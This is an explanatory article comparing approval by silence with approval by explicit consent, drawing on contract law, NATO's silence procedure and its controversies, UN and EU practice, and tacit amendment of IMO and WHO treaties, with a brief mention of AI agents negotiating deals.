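# Approval by silence and approval by explicit consent: silence procedures, objection windows and agreements made by AI agents

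## What is the difference between approval by silence and approval by a yes?

With approval by silence, a proposal takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. With approval by a yes, or affirmative consent, it takes effect only if the party says yes, so inaction means no. Governments use both. NATO adopts many texts by silence, ministers' rules in some countries become law unless parliament votes against them, and most treaties bind only the states that agree to them. People who let AI agents negotiate for them now face the same choice between confirming each deal and having a few hours to veto it.

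Approval by silence and approval by a yes differ only in the default, which is the outcome that follows if nobody acts. Suppose a café buys coffee beans at £14 a kilo, and the roaster wants £15 from March. The roaster can write "the new price applies unless you object by Friday" or "the new price applies if you agree by Friday". If the café's owner replies, the wording makes no difference, since the price goes up if the owner agrees and stays the same if the owner refuses. But if the owner is on holiday or forgets to answer, the price rises to £15 under the first letter and stays at £14 under the second.

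The first letter is an example of what diplomats call a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a set deadline. A member that objects is said to break silence. Many other arrangements work the same way without the name, so a wider term is useful. An objection window is the limited period in which an objection can stop a proposal. If no objection stops it, the proposal then takes effect or stays in effect.

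### How objection windows vary

Two objection windows can have the same default and still give objectors very different amounts of power. Windows differ in what opens them, how long they last, who may object, how many must object (the objection threshold), whether objectors must give reasons, whether the proposal is in force while the window is open, and what happens after an objection.

The table compares three procedures. The OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states, uses the first for some of its decisions. The second, from the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, covers the adoption of reports on trade disputes. A panel, normally of three people, writes the report, and the member governments, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, consider it for adoption. The third covers reservations, the statements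 by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes a provision for itself. It comes from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the British printing of the rules that states drew up in 1969.

| Feature | OSCE decision | WTO panel report | Reservation to a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | The chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and nobody there objects | Circulation of the report to members | Notice of the reservation to the other state |
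| Length | Up to an exact time that the chair names | 60 days at most, and no adoption in the first 20 | 12 months, or until the other state itself joins the treaty, if that is later |
| Who may object | Any participating state | Any member present at the meeting | Each other contracting state, for itself |
| Objection threshold | One | Every member present | One, with effect only between the objector and the reserving state |
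| Reasons | None | In writing, 10 days before the meeting | None |
| In force during the window? | No | No | Only towards states that have already accepted it |
| After an objection | The decision fails | Below the threshold, adoption goes ahead | The treaty normally still applies between the two states, without the disputed provision |

If an objection window opens when a document is circulated, it runs whether or not anybody has read the document. Windows also vary in length more than the table shows. When the chair of an assembly says "without objection, so ordered", the window lasts as long as the pause, and a member who has left the room has no chance to object. An objection there only forces a formal vote on the motion, and some members object simply to get one.

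Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the treaty continues to apply to a state until that state notifies the others that it does not intend to join. By then, officials and firms may have organised their work around the treaty, which makes objecting harder because the state has to undo those arrangements as well as refuse to join.

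An objection to a treaty reservation (the last row of the table) can be easy to make and still achieve almost nothing. Suppose a state joins a treaty but excludes the clause that sends disputes to a court, and another state objects without opposing the treaty as a whole. The clause then does not apply between the two, which is what the reserving state asked for. If the reservation rewrites a clause instead of excluding it, the objection does at least prevent the rewritten version from applying between them.

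Who holds the power probably depends most on how many objections it takes to block a decision. At one extreme, a single objection is enough. Under the WTO's ordinary rule for its Dispute Settlement Body, set out in a footnote to the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the body has decided by consensus if no member present formally objects. This is approval by silence, since no member has to vote in favor and a government that dislikes a decision helps it pass by not objecting.

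The same text reverses the rule for dispute reports. The body must adopt a panel report within 60 days unless it decides by consensus not to, or one of the parties appeals. Trade lawyers call this reverse consensus. It also applies to a complainant's request to set up a panel and to reports of the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, which the body must adopt within 30 days. Any member present can prevent the rejection of a report by objecting, and the winner of the case is a member, so a report can be rejected only if the winning government does not object. Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, adoption required ordinary consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself by objecting.

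A threshold like this makes approval close to automatic, so the rarity of blocked reports is no evidence that members liked the ones that were adopted. The losing party's effective option is to appeal, which suspends adoption. Appeals became much more powerful in December 2019, when the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needs to hear a case and an appeal could leave a report unadopted indefinitely.

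### What the law makes of silence

The roaster's first letter has weak support in contract law. Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley* describes the leading English case, from 1862, in which Paul Felthouse offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". The nephew did not reply, but he wanted to sell, and he told the auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of an auction. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him but couldn't show that the horse was already his. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had no right to impose a sale that the nephew could escape only by writing to refuse. The nephew had meant to accept, but he had not told his uncle so and had done nothing to bind himself.

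The case is better read as holding that one person cannot impose a duty to object on another just by announcing it. People often cite it to support the broader claim that silence can never be acceptance.

The UN convention on international sales of goods starts from the same rule. Article 18(1), as reprinted in a digest of cases by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2004), reads in part: "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, adds that an offeror cannot avoid this rule by stating in the offer that silence will count as acceptance. But the words "in itself" allow the circumstances to give silence that effect. In the digest, a Danish court in 1998 found no acceptance where the parties had never dealt with each other before, while a New York federal court in 1992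 held that a course of dealing had created a duty to object promptly, so delay counted as acceptance.

Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, has the exceptions in a list, which Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces. Silence accepts an offer in these cases only:

- someone takes the benefit of services, having had a reasonable chance to refuse them and reason to know that the provider expected payment;
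- the offeror has let it be understood that silence will do, and the silent party does intend to accept;
- because of previous dealings or for some other reason, it is reasonable to expect the silent party to give notice of a refusal.

Under the second of these, the nephew might well have sold his horse. The third is the roaster's best hope, if the café has let earlier price rises pass without comment. It can also bind sellers. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (Chicago-Kent College of Law), a buyer ordered meal, and the seller's salesman had a chance every week to tell him that the firm was rejecting the order, but nobody did. The buyer asked for shipment, believing he had a contract, and the court agreed because the seller had taken unreasonably long to answer.

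The second exception depends on whether the silent party intended to accept, which nobody else can see. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, observed that silence can have various causes and stays ambiguous even when the offer states that silence will count as assent. The Virginia state purchasing manual, in VITA's *Acceptance by silence*, drops the test of intention: if a supplier has given an agency reason to understand that silence will count as acceptance, and the agency stays silent, it has in effect accepted. This rule is easier to apply than the Restatement's version, but much harsher on an agency too busy to reply to every offer.

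By contrast, EU data protection law never treats silence as consent. Under recital 32 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), consent to the use of personal data requires a "clear affirmative act", and silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not qualify. Recital 42 requires the organisation relying on consent to prove that it was given. In a case about website cookies, the EU's Court of Justice also held under older directives that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. White & Case's *CJEU pre-ticked checkboxes for cookies are invalid* (2019) summarises the court's reasoning that a user must have *given* consent, and that failing to untick a box does not count as giving it.

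An organisation can't record somebody's inaction as a yes, but it can often process their data without consent. One possible ground is its "legitimate interests", and under recital 47 direct marketing may be one of them.

Treaty law uses both explicit consent and silence. Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, a state expresses its consent to a treaty by signature, ratification, accession or another listed act, "or by any other means if so agreed". Those last words leave room for treaties whose amendments bind every state that does not object in time. Under Article 20(5), a state is considered to have accepted another state's reservation if it does not object within 12 months, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If a treaty with 150 parties required explicit acceptance instead, every reservation would need 149 replies.

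The Convention also treats burdens and benefits differently. Under Article 35, a treaty can impose an obligation on an outside state only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, an outside state must also assent to a right, but the treaty's parties may presume its assent until it indicates otherwise. This seems sensible, since a state that overlooks a benefit loses little. The 12-month rule is harder to justify this way, because a reservation can take away something the other parties bargained for, although it also releases them from the same provision towards the reserving state.

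### The case for each design

Approval by silence takes less of members' attention than approval by a yes, and it keeps a text from stalling because someone neglected to answer. Suppose an organisation has 30 members, none of whom opposes a text, and each independently has a 95% chance of answering before the deadline. If adoption takes 30 yeses, the text goes through on time with probability 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. If adoption takes only the absence of an objection, it always goes through. But if one member does oppose the text, that member has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, and the text is then adopted despite its opposition. Silence therefore suits bodies with many members and many texts that hardly anyone minds, but it suits them less well the more harm one unwanted text could do. The EU's Council of ministers, for instance, uses it for replies to parliamentary questions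 and for appointments to advisory committees.

The argument for explicit consent is that an identifiable person takes responsibility for it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a state consents through its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or through someone whose authority to act is clear from a formal document or from the circumstances. Others can later ask that person why they agreed. When approval is by silence, nobody signs. An official who let the deadline pass may have studied the text and approved of it, skimmed it, or never received it, and the record is the same in each case. A yes doesn't prove that anybody read the text either, since people click "I agree" on websites without reading the terms, but it does prove that the question reached someone and that they responded.

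## How does NATO's silence procedure work?

NATO's 32 members make all their decisions by consensus, and "there is no voting at NATO" (NATO, 2023). The silence procedure is one way of establishing that a consensus exists. The founding treaty sets few rules for how the allies should decide. Article 10 requires "unanimous agreement" to invite a new member, and for nearly everything else the allies rely on custom.

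The defence analyst Leo Michel set out the steps in a memo for Sweden's defence research agency, FOI (2024). A proposal can come from the Secretary General, from NATO's civil servants (the International Staff) or from any ally. Officials discuss it in committees and working groups, between national missions at headquarters, and in capitals. If the matter needs a written decision but the diplomats can't yet give their governments' final positions, the Secretary General or the committee's chair can circulate the draft with a deadline. An ally that breaks silence must do so in writing to the International Staff, and the draft then normally goes back to the committee for more work.

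The procedure has no vote, so an ally can't formally abstain. An ally that dislikes a text can either stop it for everybody or let it pass in everybody's name. The Secretary General can lobby a reluctant government but can't overrule it. According to Michel's earlier study, *NATO Decisionmaking* (2003), an official who tried to would probably make things worse, because other allies would fear the precedent and object in sympathy.

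Gallis's briefing for the US Congress, *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2003), distinguishes this kind of consensus from unanimity, which would require every ally to vote in favour explicitly. The admission of new members shows how much the default matters, because each ally has to ratify an accession under its own constitution. Sweden could not join until Turkey and Hungary finished ratifying its accession in early 2024. Under a silence procedure, the same delay would have let Sweden in.

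### Bargaining before the deadline

By the time a chair sets a deadline, the allies have usually settled most of their differences. When NATO planned its peace operation in Bosnia in the 1990s, a working group of colonels from 18 countries met for eight months to draft the document on deployments. The Military Committee approved the draft, and then the ambassadors of all 19 allies refined the wording in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body. Any government with a serious complaint had two chances over most of a year to get the text changed.

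Some of the bargaining takes place in smaller groups. In the 1980s and 1990s, senior American, British, French and German officials met informally to discuss sensitive issues before raising them at NATO. Italy resented this, and the four began to include Italian officials case by case. A government outside such a group still has its veto, but it may not see a proposal until the largest allies have agreed on it, when it is harder to change.

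Proposals can also fail during consultation. In May 2026 Secretary General Mark Rutte wanted each ally to commit 0.25% of its GDP to military aid for Ukraine, and hoped that the allies would approve the plan at their summit in Ankara. Ukrainska Pravda's *Five major NATO powers block NATO plan for additional military aid* (2026), which relays a report in the *Telegraph*, names Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Canada as the opponents. At least seven allies that already spent more than this supported the plan, but Rutte conceded before the summit that it would not go forward. Because the opponents made their position clear during consultation, a count of broken silences would not include this defeat.

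### Greece and the Kosovo air campaign

The main argument for the silence procedure is that it lets a government acquiesce in a decision (choose not to stop it) without endorsing it. The standard example is Greece in 1999, when NATO went to war with the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

The allies had no UN Security Council resolution authorising force, and they gave up seeking one when Russia signalled that it would veto it. Some governments stressed the humanitarian case for intervening, while others worried about attacking a sovereign state. The Greek government was in the most awkward position, as the other allies knew, because polls put about 95% of its public against intervention. Greece could have broken silence on the key decisions authorising force but chose not to. Joining a consensus carries no firm obligation to contribute forces, so Greece was free to stay out of the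 combat missions, and it did.

Javier Solana, then Secretary General, also reduced awkward moments by using a "summary of discussions" to reconcile the allies' views without singling any of them out. The Council authorised him to start, suspend or end the first phase of air strikes. After that, it had to consent to each escalation to a new class of targets, but not to each target. With fewer decisions to make, Greece had to choose between its allies and its voters less often.

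Michel argues that in a show of hands, the Greek government might have given in to pressure at home to vote against the campaign, which could have made it easier for one or two other reluctant allies to do the same. This is plausible but speculative, and it depends on the voting rules. If the allies had been able to abstain, Greece could have done so, and the campaign might have gone ahead anyway. Unlike abstaining, staying silent doesn't require a doubtful government to do anything that its voters or allies can see.

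It is less clear that a government can acquiesce without sharing responsibility for the result. Gallis reports that the allies, lacking a UN resolution, decided that the consent of 19 governments gave the campaign a measure of legitimacy. The Greek government, one of the 19, could truthfully tell voters that it had never voted for the war, while NATO could truthfully tell other countries that every member had agreed to it. But the more it matters that Greece never voted for the war, the less legitimacy its consent gave the campaign.

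Under NATO's rule, one written objection would have held up the decision. The Greek government therefore had more power over the outcome than it would have had in a majority vote, where a Greek no would probably have changed nothing. A Greek voter who opposed the war could reasonably have blamed the government for staying silent.

### The dispute over Turkey in 2003

Four years later the procedure failed to produce agreement. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and in late January 2003 it suggested that NATO's military staff start planning the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. France, Germany, Belgium and at first Luxembourg resisted. They considered the planning premature and feared it would signal that NATO had accepted the "logic of war" while the UN was still debating.

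Secretary General George Robertson put the request under a silence procedure, and France, Germany and Belgium broke silence in writing. The two American accounts differ on the order of events. Michel writes that Turkey formally asked for consultations on 10 February and that the three governments broke silence after that. Gallis writes that they blocked the American request first and that Turkey then made its own. Both accounts agree on how the dispute ended. The allies moved the matter from the Council to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their opposition. The committee approved the planning on 16 February and the assistance itself, including surveillance aircraft and missile defences, three days later.

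The other allies changed who was entitled to object so that France was excluded, and reached a consensus without overruling it. Gallis notes that this raised the question of whether the United States and others were trying to avoid or weaken the consensus principle. The allies could not do the same today, because France rejoined the military structures in 2009 and the allies dissolved the committee in 2010.

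In Washington, the affair prompted calls to abolish the consensus rule, which Senator Jack Reed called "antiquated". Secretary of State Colin Powell defended it, saying that no ally, including the United States, would let the alliance decide on defence commitments without its agreement. The Senate settled for a non-binding request that the president raise the subject at NATO, where the allies could change the rule only by consensus. They had sometimes acted quickly under the rule, as when they invoked the treaty's mutual defence clause within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

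### Isolation and hidden dissent

Belgium's change of position supports the main objection to the silence procedure, that governments may keep quiet because they fear standing alone. Gallis describes Belgium as "now isolated" after Germany gave way. He also thinks the procedure works better when only one government is opposed, because that government may hold back from sending the letter of opposition. Michel says more vaguely that Belgium and Germany compromised "for a variety of reasons", so isolation may not fully explain Belgium's change.

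When allies stay silent for fear of objecting alone, there can be more dissent than any one government knows about. Suppose five of the 32 allies oppose a text, and each would object if it knew another would. If they haven't compared notes, all five may let the deadline pass, and the text is adopted as if no one opposed it. This is unlikely on a question as prominent as Iraq, because ambassadors talk to each other constantly and usually know who is unhappy. It seems more likely with a minor text handled by a single junior official in each capital.

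The procedure may instead make dissent easier, because a government can send a letter rather than confront its allies across the table. Dial (2022), in *To Protect the Pledge*, says that an ally can raise its concern anonymously. This overstates the protection, since the International Staff receives the objection in writing and leaks soon exposed the three governments in 2003. Sending a letter is probably easier than speaking up in a meeting but harder than doing nothing, so whether the procedure encourages or suppresses dissent would depend on what the government would have done without it.

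Dial also notes that allies sometimes make side deals, trading resources for political or military support, and that the silence procedure lets them plausibly deny it. A government may therefore have stayed silent because it got something in return, and its citizens cannot tell. A public vote would not reveal the side deal either, but it would show whether the government supported the decision.

Objections are nearly as hard to see from outside. NATO does not publish who breaks silence, so nobody outside the alliance can calculate an objection rate. Most known cases came out because somebody, sometimes the objector, had a reason to leak them. Others stay obscure for years. Michel mentions that in late 2001 a single ally blocked planning for NATO support to humanitarian relief in Afghanistan, and he says only that it was not the United States.

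Secrecy also covers refusals made in meetings. In July 2026 Turkey declined to approve a €27 billion upgrade of NATO's military fuel pipelines at a meeting of the allies' envoys, although the allies had reached a provisional compromise that month. *Turkey holds up NATO’s €27B fuel pipeline revamp deal* (Jack, 2026) cites two diplomats, who would speak only anonymously, as saying that Turkey wanted priority funding for its own projects.

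### Spain and the 5% target

Spain's objection in June 2025 became public almost immediately. Rutte had sent the allies a draft declaration for their summit in The Hague. It committed them to spend 3.5% of GDP a year on their militaries by 2035, and another 1.5% on related purposes. LaPresse (2025) reported that the text would become final if no country objected. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez broke the silence the next day by writing to Rutte. His letter, which González described in *The Diplomat in Spain*, asked for "a more flexible formula" that would exclude Spain from the target.

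By that weekend the allies had a new draft that replaced "we commit" with "allies commit". According to Polskie Radio (2025), the change let Sánchez argue that the pledge did not bind Spain. Rutte also sent him a letter, quoted in Fortune (2025), confirming that Spain would have "flexibility" to "determine its own sovereign path" to NATO's targets for troops and weapons. Sánchez said meeting those targets would take 2.1% of GDP, "nothing more, nothing less".

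The revised text passed when its own silence period ran out. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista says this happened on Saturday night, while Gray, Siebold and Bayer (2025), in *NATO countries approve Hague summit statement with 5% defence spending goal*, date the agreement to Sunday. The diplomats told them that all 32 allies had approved the text, although it would become official only when the leaders approved it at the summit. Sánchez (2025), in *Declaración institucional del Presidente del Gobierno sobre el acuerdo con la OTAN*, described the result to Spaniards as a "very positive" agreement between Spain and NATO.

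Like Greece, Spain joined a consensus without intending to carry its main burden, but Spain first objected and then let a vaguer text pass. Two decades earlier, Gallis had noted that vague wording can give political cover to a government that wants to interpret a NATO decision in its own way at home. Spain's silence on the second draft counted the same as the silence of an ally that meant to spend the full 5%. The letters and the declaration have to be read together to see what Spain agreed to.

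### The EU and the United Nations

The European Union also uses a silence procedure in foreign policy. The rules of procedure of its Council of ministers let the chair send a text to the capitals over a secure network called COREU and set a deadline based on how urgent the matter is.

For foreign policy decisions that require unanimity, though, the EU has an option that NATO lacks. A member state can abstain and formally declare that it will not apply the decision, while accepting that the decision commits the Union. Cyprus did this in 2008, when the EU set up a police and justice mission in Kosovo. Like Greece nine years earlier, it had doubts about a mission but did not want to block it. But Cyprus put its reservation on record, so nobody had to infer it from silence. This arrangement seems better for anyone who wants to know where governments stand, though it seems less suited to a government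 that would rather not disclose its position.

NATO's silence procedure leaves each ally with the veto it already had, but a similar procedure temporarily gave states a new veto at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly normally votes, by simple majority or by two-thirds on important questions. When the pandemic stopped it from meeting in March 2020, it temporarily allowed its president to circulate drafts under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours. Any of the 193 member states could then block a draft by objecting, even if that state would have been outvoted under the normal rules.

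In June 2020 Britain broke silence on a UN General Assembly declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary, on behalf of itself, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. The six governments objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which they thought too close to a Chinese Communist Party slogan, and negotiators changed the wording. In September, when delegates were meeting in person again, the Assembly voted 169 to 2 for a broad resolution on the pandemic. The United States and Israel voted against it, and either could have blocked it under the silence procedure.

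## What happens when treaty amendments bind every state that does not object?

Governments amend some technical treaties by tacit acceptance, a rule under which an amendment binds every state that does not object in time. A state that objects usually exempts only itself, and many states must object to stop the amendment, whereas at NATO one objection stops a text for everybody. Under the older rule, explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after enough states have formally accepted it.

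### Why the IMO stopped waiting for acceptances

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency where governments write the rules for international shipping, began using tacit acceptance because its amendments were failing to take effect. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect.

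Most of the changes were technical, so opposition probably doesn't explain the failure. Formal acceptance takes work by each government, sometimes including a vote in parliament, and a busy ministry has little reason to hurry over a new rule on ships' equipment. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined a treaty. An amendment to a treaty with 60 parties needed 40 acceptances, but it needed 60 if 30 more states joined while it was pending.

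In 1974 governments put the contents of the stranded amendments into a new SOLAS and made silence count as acceptance of later changes to its technical rules. MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, has a similar rule. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the shipowners' association BIMCO, tacit acceptance has for 50 years been the norm for amending both treaties. New treaties still need explicit consent, which can take a long time. Governments adopted a convention on recycling ships in 2009, and it came into force in 2025.

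### The two routes in MARPOL

MARPOL's detailed rules are in annexes, and Annex VI deals with air pollution. Article 16 of the treaty sets out two ways to amend an annex. Both begin with a vote in the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee, where an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting to be adopted.

The committee then normally opens an objection window of at least ten months. When the window closes, the amendment counts as accepted unless objections have come from at least one third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. The amendment takes effect six months later, so shipowners know the date at least 16 months ahead. When it adopts an amendment, the committee can instead require explicit acceptance.

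| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A party's silence | Helps the amendment | Hurts the amendment |
| Threshold | Fails if one third of the parties object, or parties with half of world tonnage | Succeeds once two thirds of the parties accept, if they have half of world tonnage |
| Time limit | Set at adoption, at least 10 months away | None |
| Entry into force | 6 months after the window closes | 6 months after enough acceptances arrive |
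| Who has to comply | Every party except those that declined in time | Only the parties that accepted |

The same opinions among governments can produce different results under tacit and explicit acceptance. Suppose a treaty has 105 parties, of which 50 want an amendment, 25 oppose it and 30 never get round to answering. Leaving tonnage aside, the amendment takes effect under tacit acceptance, because stopping it would take 35 objections. Under explicit acceptance it fails, because it needs 70 acceptances and has only 50.

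The tonnage test can make a few states very powerful. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping. With one or two other large flag states, they could stop an amendment by objecting under the tacit route or by doing nothing under the explicit route.

A party can also opt out of an amendment by declaring, before the amendment takes effect, that it doesn't accept the change or that its express approval is necessary. This gives limited protection, because governments that apply MARPOL must not treat ships from states not bound by the rules more favourably than other ships. The objector's shipowners may therefore have to comply anyway when they call at foreign ports. This gives an opponent good reason to try to stop the amendment altogether.

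### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 the committee approved a draft amendment to Annex VI called the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and require ships that exceed the limits to pay into a fund. The vote was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, and the United States did not attend.

The 63 supporters were 80% of those who voted for or against, above the two thirds needed for adoption. But Annex VI has more than 100 parties, so 63 acceptances would not have been enough if parties had to accept the framework explicitly. Silence from the governments that abstained would therefore have helped the framework under tacit acceptance but blocked it under explicit acceptance.

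When governments met in October 2025 to adopt the text, many of them supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance. Others insisted that the IMO keep using tacit acceptance, as it always had. BIMCO explains that the drafters had written the text for tacit acceptance, with fixed dates starting as soon as the 16 months ended. Under explicit acceptance, the starting date would have been unknown, and the framework might never have taken effect. If it had taken effect late, some of its requirements might have applied retroactively. Shipowners choosing fuels for their next ships had an obvious interest in avoiding this.

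Those who wanted explicit acceptance argued that the framework went far beyond an ordinary amendment. It would push ships towards fuels that are scarce and likely to be very expensive, and its fund was expected to collect vast sums. Several governments thought an economic measure like this fell outside MARPOL's scope, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use the treaty for it if they chose. The United States rejected any scheme in which a UN body collects money.

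This argument has some merit, since a government that agreed decades ago to be bound by technical rules unless it objected may not have expected a levy to bind it in the same way. But the proposal also suited governments that wanted the framework to fail, because they would no longer have had to find a third of the parties to object. It is hard to tell how many supporters cared about the principle.

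The committee came close to voting on the procedure, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including one on a new emission control area in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO, which wants tacit acceptance for any revised version, took comfort from the lack of a vote, saying that "not taking a decision does not set a precedent."

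The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. The IMO instead gave that day to the committee's regular meeting, which ended with adoption deferred again, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained the deferral by saying that governments were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification.

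The meeting produced a three-page outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the framework's two tiers with a single path of emission targets, which would split in two at a later, unspecified date. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in decarbonisation projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund.

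World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for the delay and says that most countries backed the framework's core design. "A handful" is hard to reconcile with the 57 votes for adjournment a year earlier, though some of those governments may have wanted more time rather than a different result.

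According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), governments will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027, after a working group the week before. The committee meets again in October, and the adjourned session could resume the following week.

The acceptance procedure is formally still open, because the committee has to choose a procedure whenever it adopts an amendment, and it has not yet adopted this one. The reported arguments in December were about money and targets, and neither Carbon Brief nor The Maritime Executive mentions the procedure. The planned dates suggest that the negotiators are assuming tacit acceptance, since nobody could name a year for entry into force under explicit acceptance. Gao gives 2029 for entry into force and January 2030 for the start of the first compliance period. If governments adopted a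 text in October 2027, the 16-month minimum would end in February 2029.

But the old objection has come back in another form. According to Ship & Bunker, several delegations argued in the working group before the December meeting that any mandatory payment falls outside Annex VI. If they prevailed, supporters of a levy would probably need a separate treaty. That treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, so opponents would get a requirement of explicit acceptance without having to win a vote on it.

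The choice of procedure also affects how exposed supporters are to retaliation. The Maritime Executive, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the effort. A government worried about sanctions could accept tacitly by not objecting, whereas explicit acceptance would require it to send the IMO a formal document, which is much easier to punish.

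### Eleven rejections of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on preventing and reporting the international spread of disease. Amendments adopted by the World Health Assembly also bind every state that does not object in time. A state that objects in time stays under the earlier version, but the amendment still takes effect for the others, however many states object.

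In 2022 governments shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10, and the wait before they take effect from 24 months to 12. These changes were the only part of a broad American package that they could agree on that year. On 1 June 2024 they adopted a much larger set of amendments, again by consensus. These created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", required each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and added provisions on fair access to medical products. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, so most had until 19 July 2025 to object.

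When the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, 11 of the 196 parties (5.6%) had rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines needed parliamentary approval first and planned to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Some of them might never have objected if the objection window had still been 18 months. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected for political reasons, mostly about sovereignty.

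The United States sent its rejection one day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the amendments would expand the WHO's authority in emergencies at the expense of American sovereignty, that the wording was vague and that the public had too little say. The sovereignty complaint seems overstated, because the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. But Rubio and Kennedy were right that they had to act, because the amendments would otherwise have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO, which it did in January 2026.

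The figure of 11 was also provisional. Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia and the Netherlands had rejected the 2022 change, so they still had the old 18-month period to object, which ran until March 2026. The new rules were due to take effect in September 2026 for any of the four that didn't object. Palestine joined the regulations in December 2025, bringing the number of parties to 197.

When a rejection exempts only the state that objects, the rules differ between states. If the WHO's Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, some governments will not have accepted that category of emergency. It is also unclear whether they may sit on the new committee that oversees how states carry out the regulations. MARPOL's thresholds are meant to limit these differences. If a third of the parties reject an amendment, it doesn't take effect for anyone.

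### Does the default change what states accept?

The main evidence comes from treaty clauses about the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) studied how multilateral treaties let states vary their commitments, and one of her comparisons concerns the court's power to hear disputes about a treaty.

Under an opt-in clause, the court has jurisdiction over a party only if that party declares its acceptance. Under an opt-out clause, the court has jurisdiction unless the party declares that it doesn't accept it. Other treaties provide for jurisdiction without mentioning an opt-out, but leave states an implied right to exclude it by reservation. In all three cases a government can get the result it wants with one declaration, so the wording should make little difference if states weigh advantages and disadvantages, as is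 standardly assumed.

States' acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction varies greatly with the default. van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, reports Galbraith's finding that, on average, 5% of parties accept it under opt-in clauses, 80% under opt-out clauses, and 95% where they have only an implied right to make reservations. Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, notes that only the Netherlands had used the UN climate convention's opt-in clause at the time of the study.

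Galbraith attributes the pattern to framing, and van Aaken compares it to the effect of defaults on individuals' choices. But nobody assigned clauses to treaties at random, so the wording may not have caused all of the gap.

Differences in membership can't explain much of the gap among the largest treaties, because nearly every state belongs to them. The UN convention on discrimination against women, which lets states opt out of the court's jurisdiction, has almost as many parties as the climate convention, which requires them to opt in. Most parties to the women's convention have not opted out, and these are largely the same governments that never opted in under the climate convention.

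States may view women's rights and climate change differently. They rarely sue each other over how they treat their own citizens, so accepting the court's jurisdiction on women's rights may seem to carry little risk. A case about climate damage could be very expensive for a large emitter. Opt-in clauses are common in environmental treaties, and opt-out clauses are common in treaties on human rights and terrorism, so any difference between the two types of clause partly reflects the subjects of the treaties.

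Negotiators also choose the clause, which seems the most serious problem for a causal reading. If many governments at a conference refuse to let the court judge them, an opt-in clause may be the most they will sign. Their resistance then produces both the clause and the low rate of acceptance. Negotiators' choices may also help explain the gap between 80% and 95%, which the default can't account for because silence means yes in both groups. Negotiators may write an explicit opt-out clause when they expect many governments to want to leave, or the clause may remind governments that they can.

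Galbraith's comparison of human rights treaties also suggests that the default is not the only thing that affects whether states consent. States join optional protocols, which are separate documents, at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses in the main treaty, even though both require explicit consent. According to van Aaken, Galbraith explains this by salience, meaning that a separate document is harder to overlook. A separate document also gives campaigners something to ask a government to ratify.

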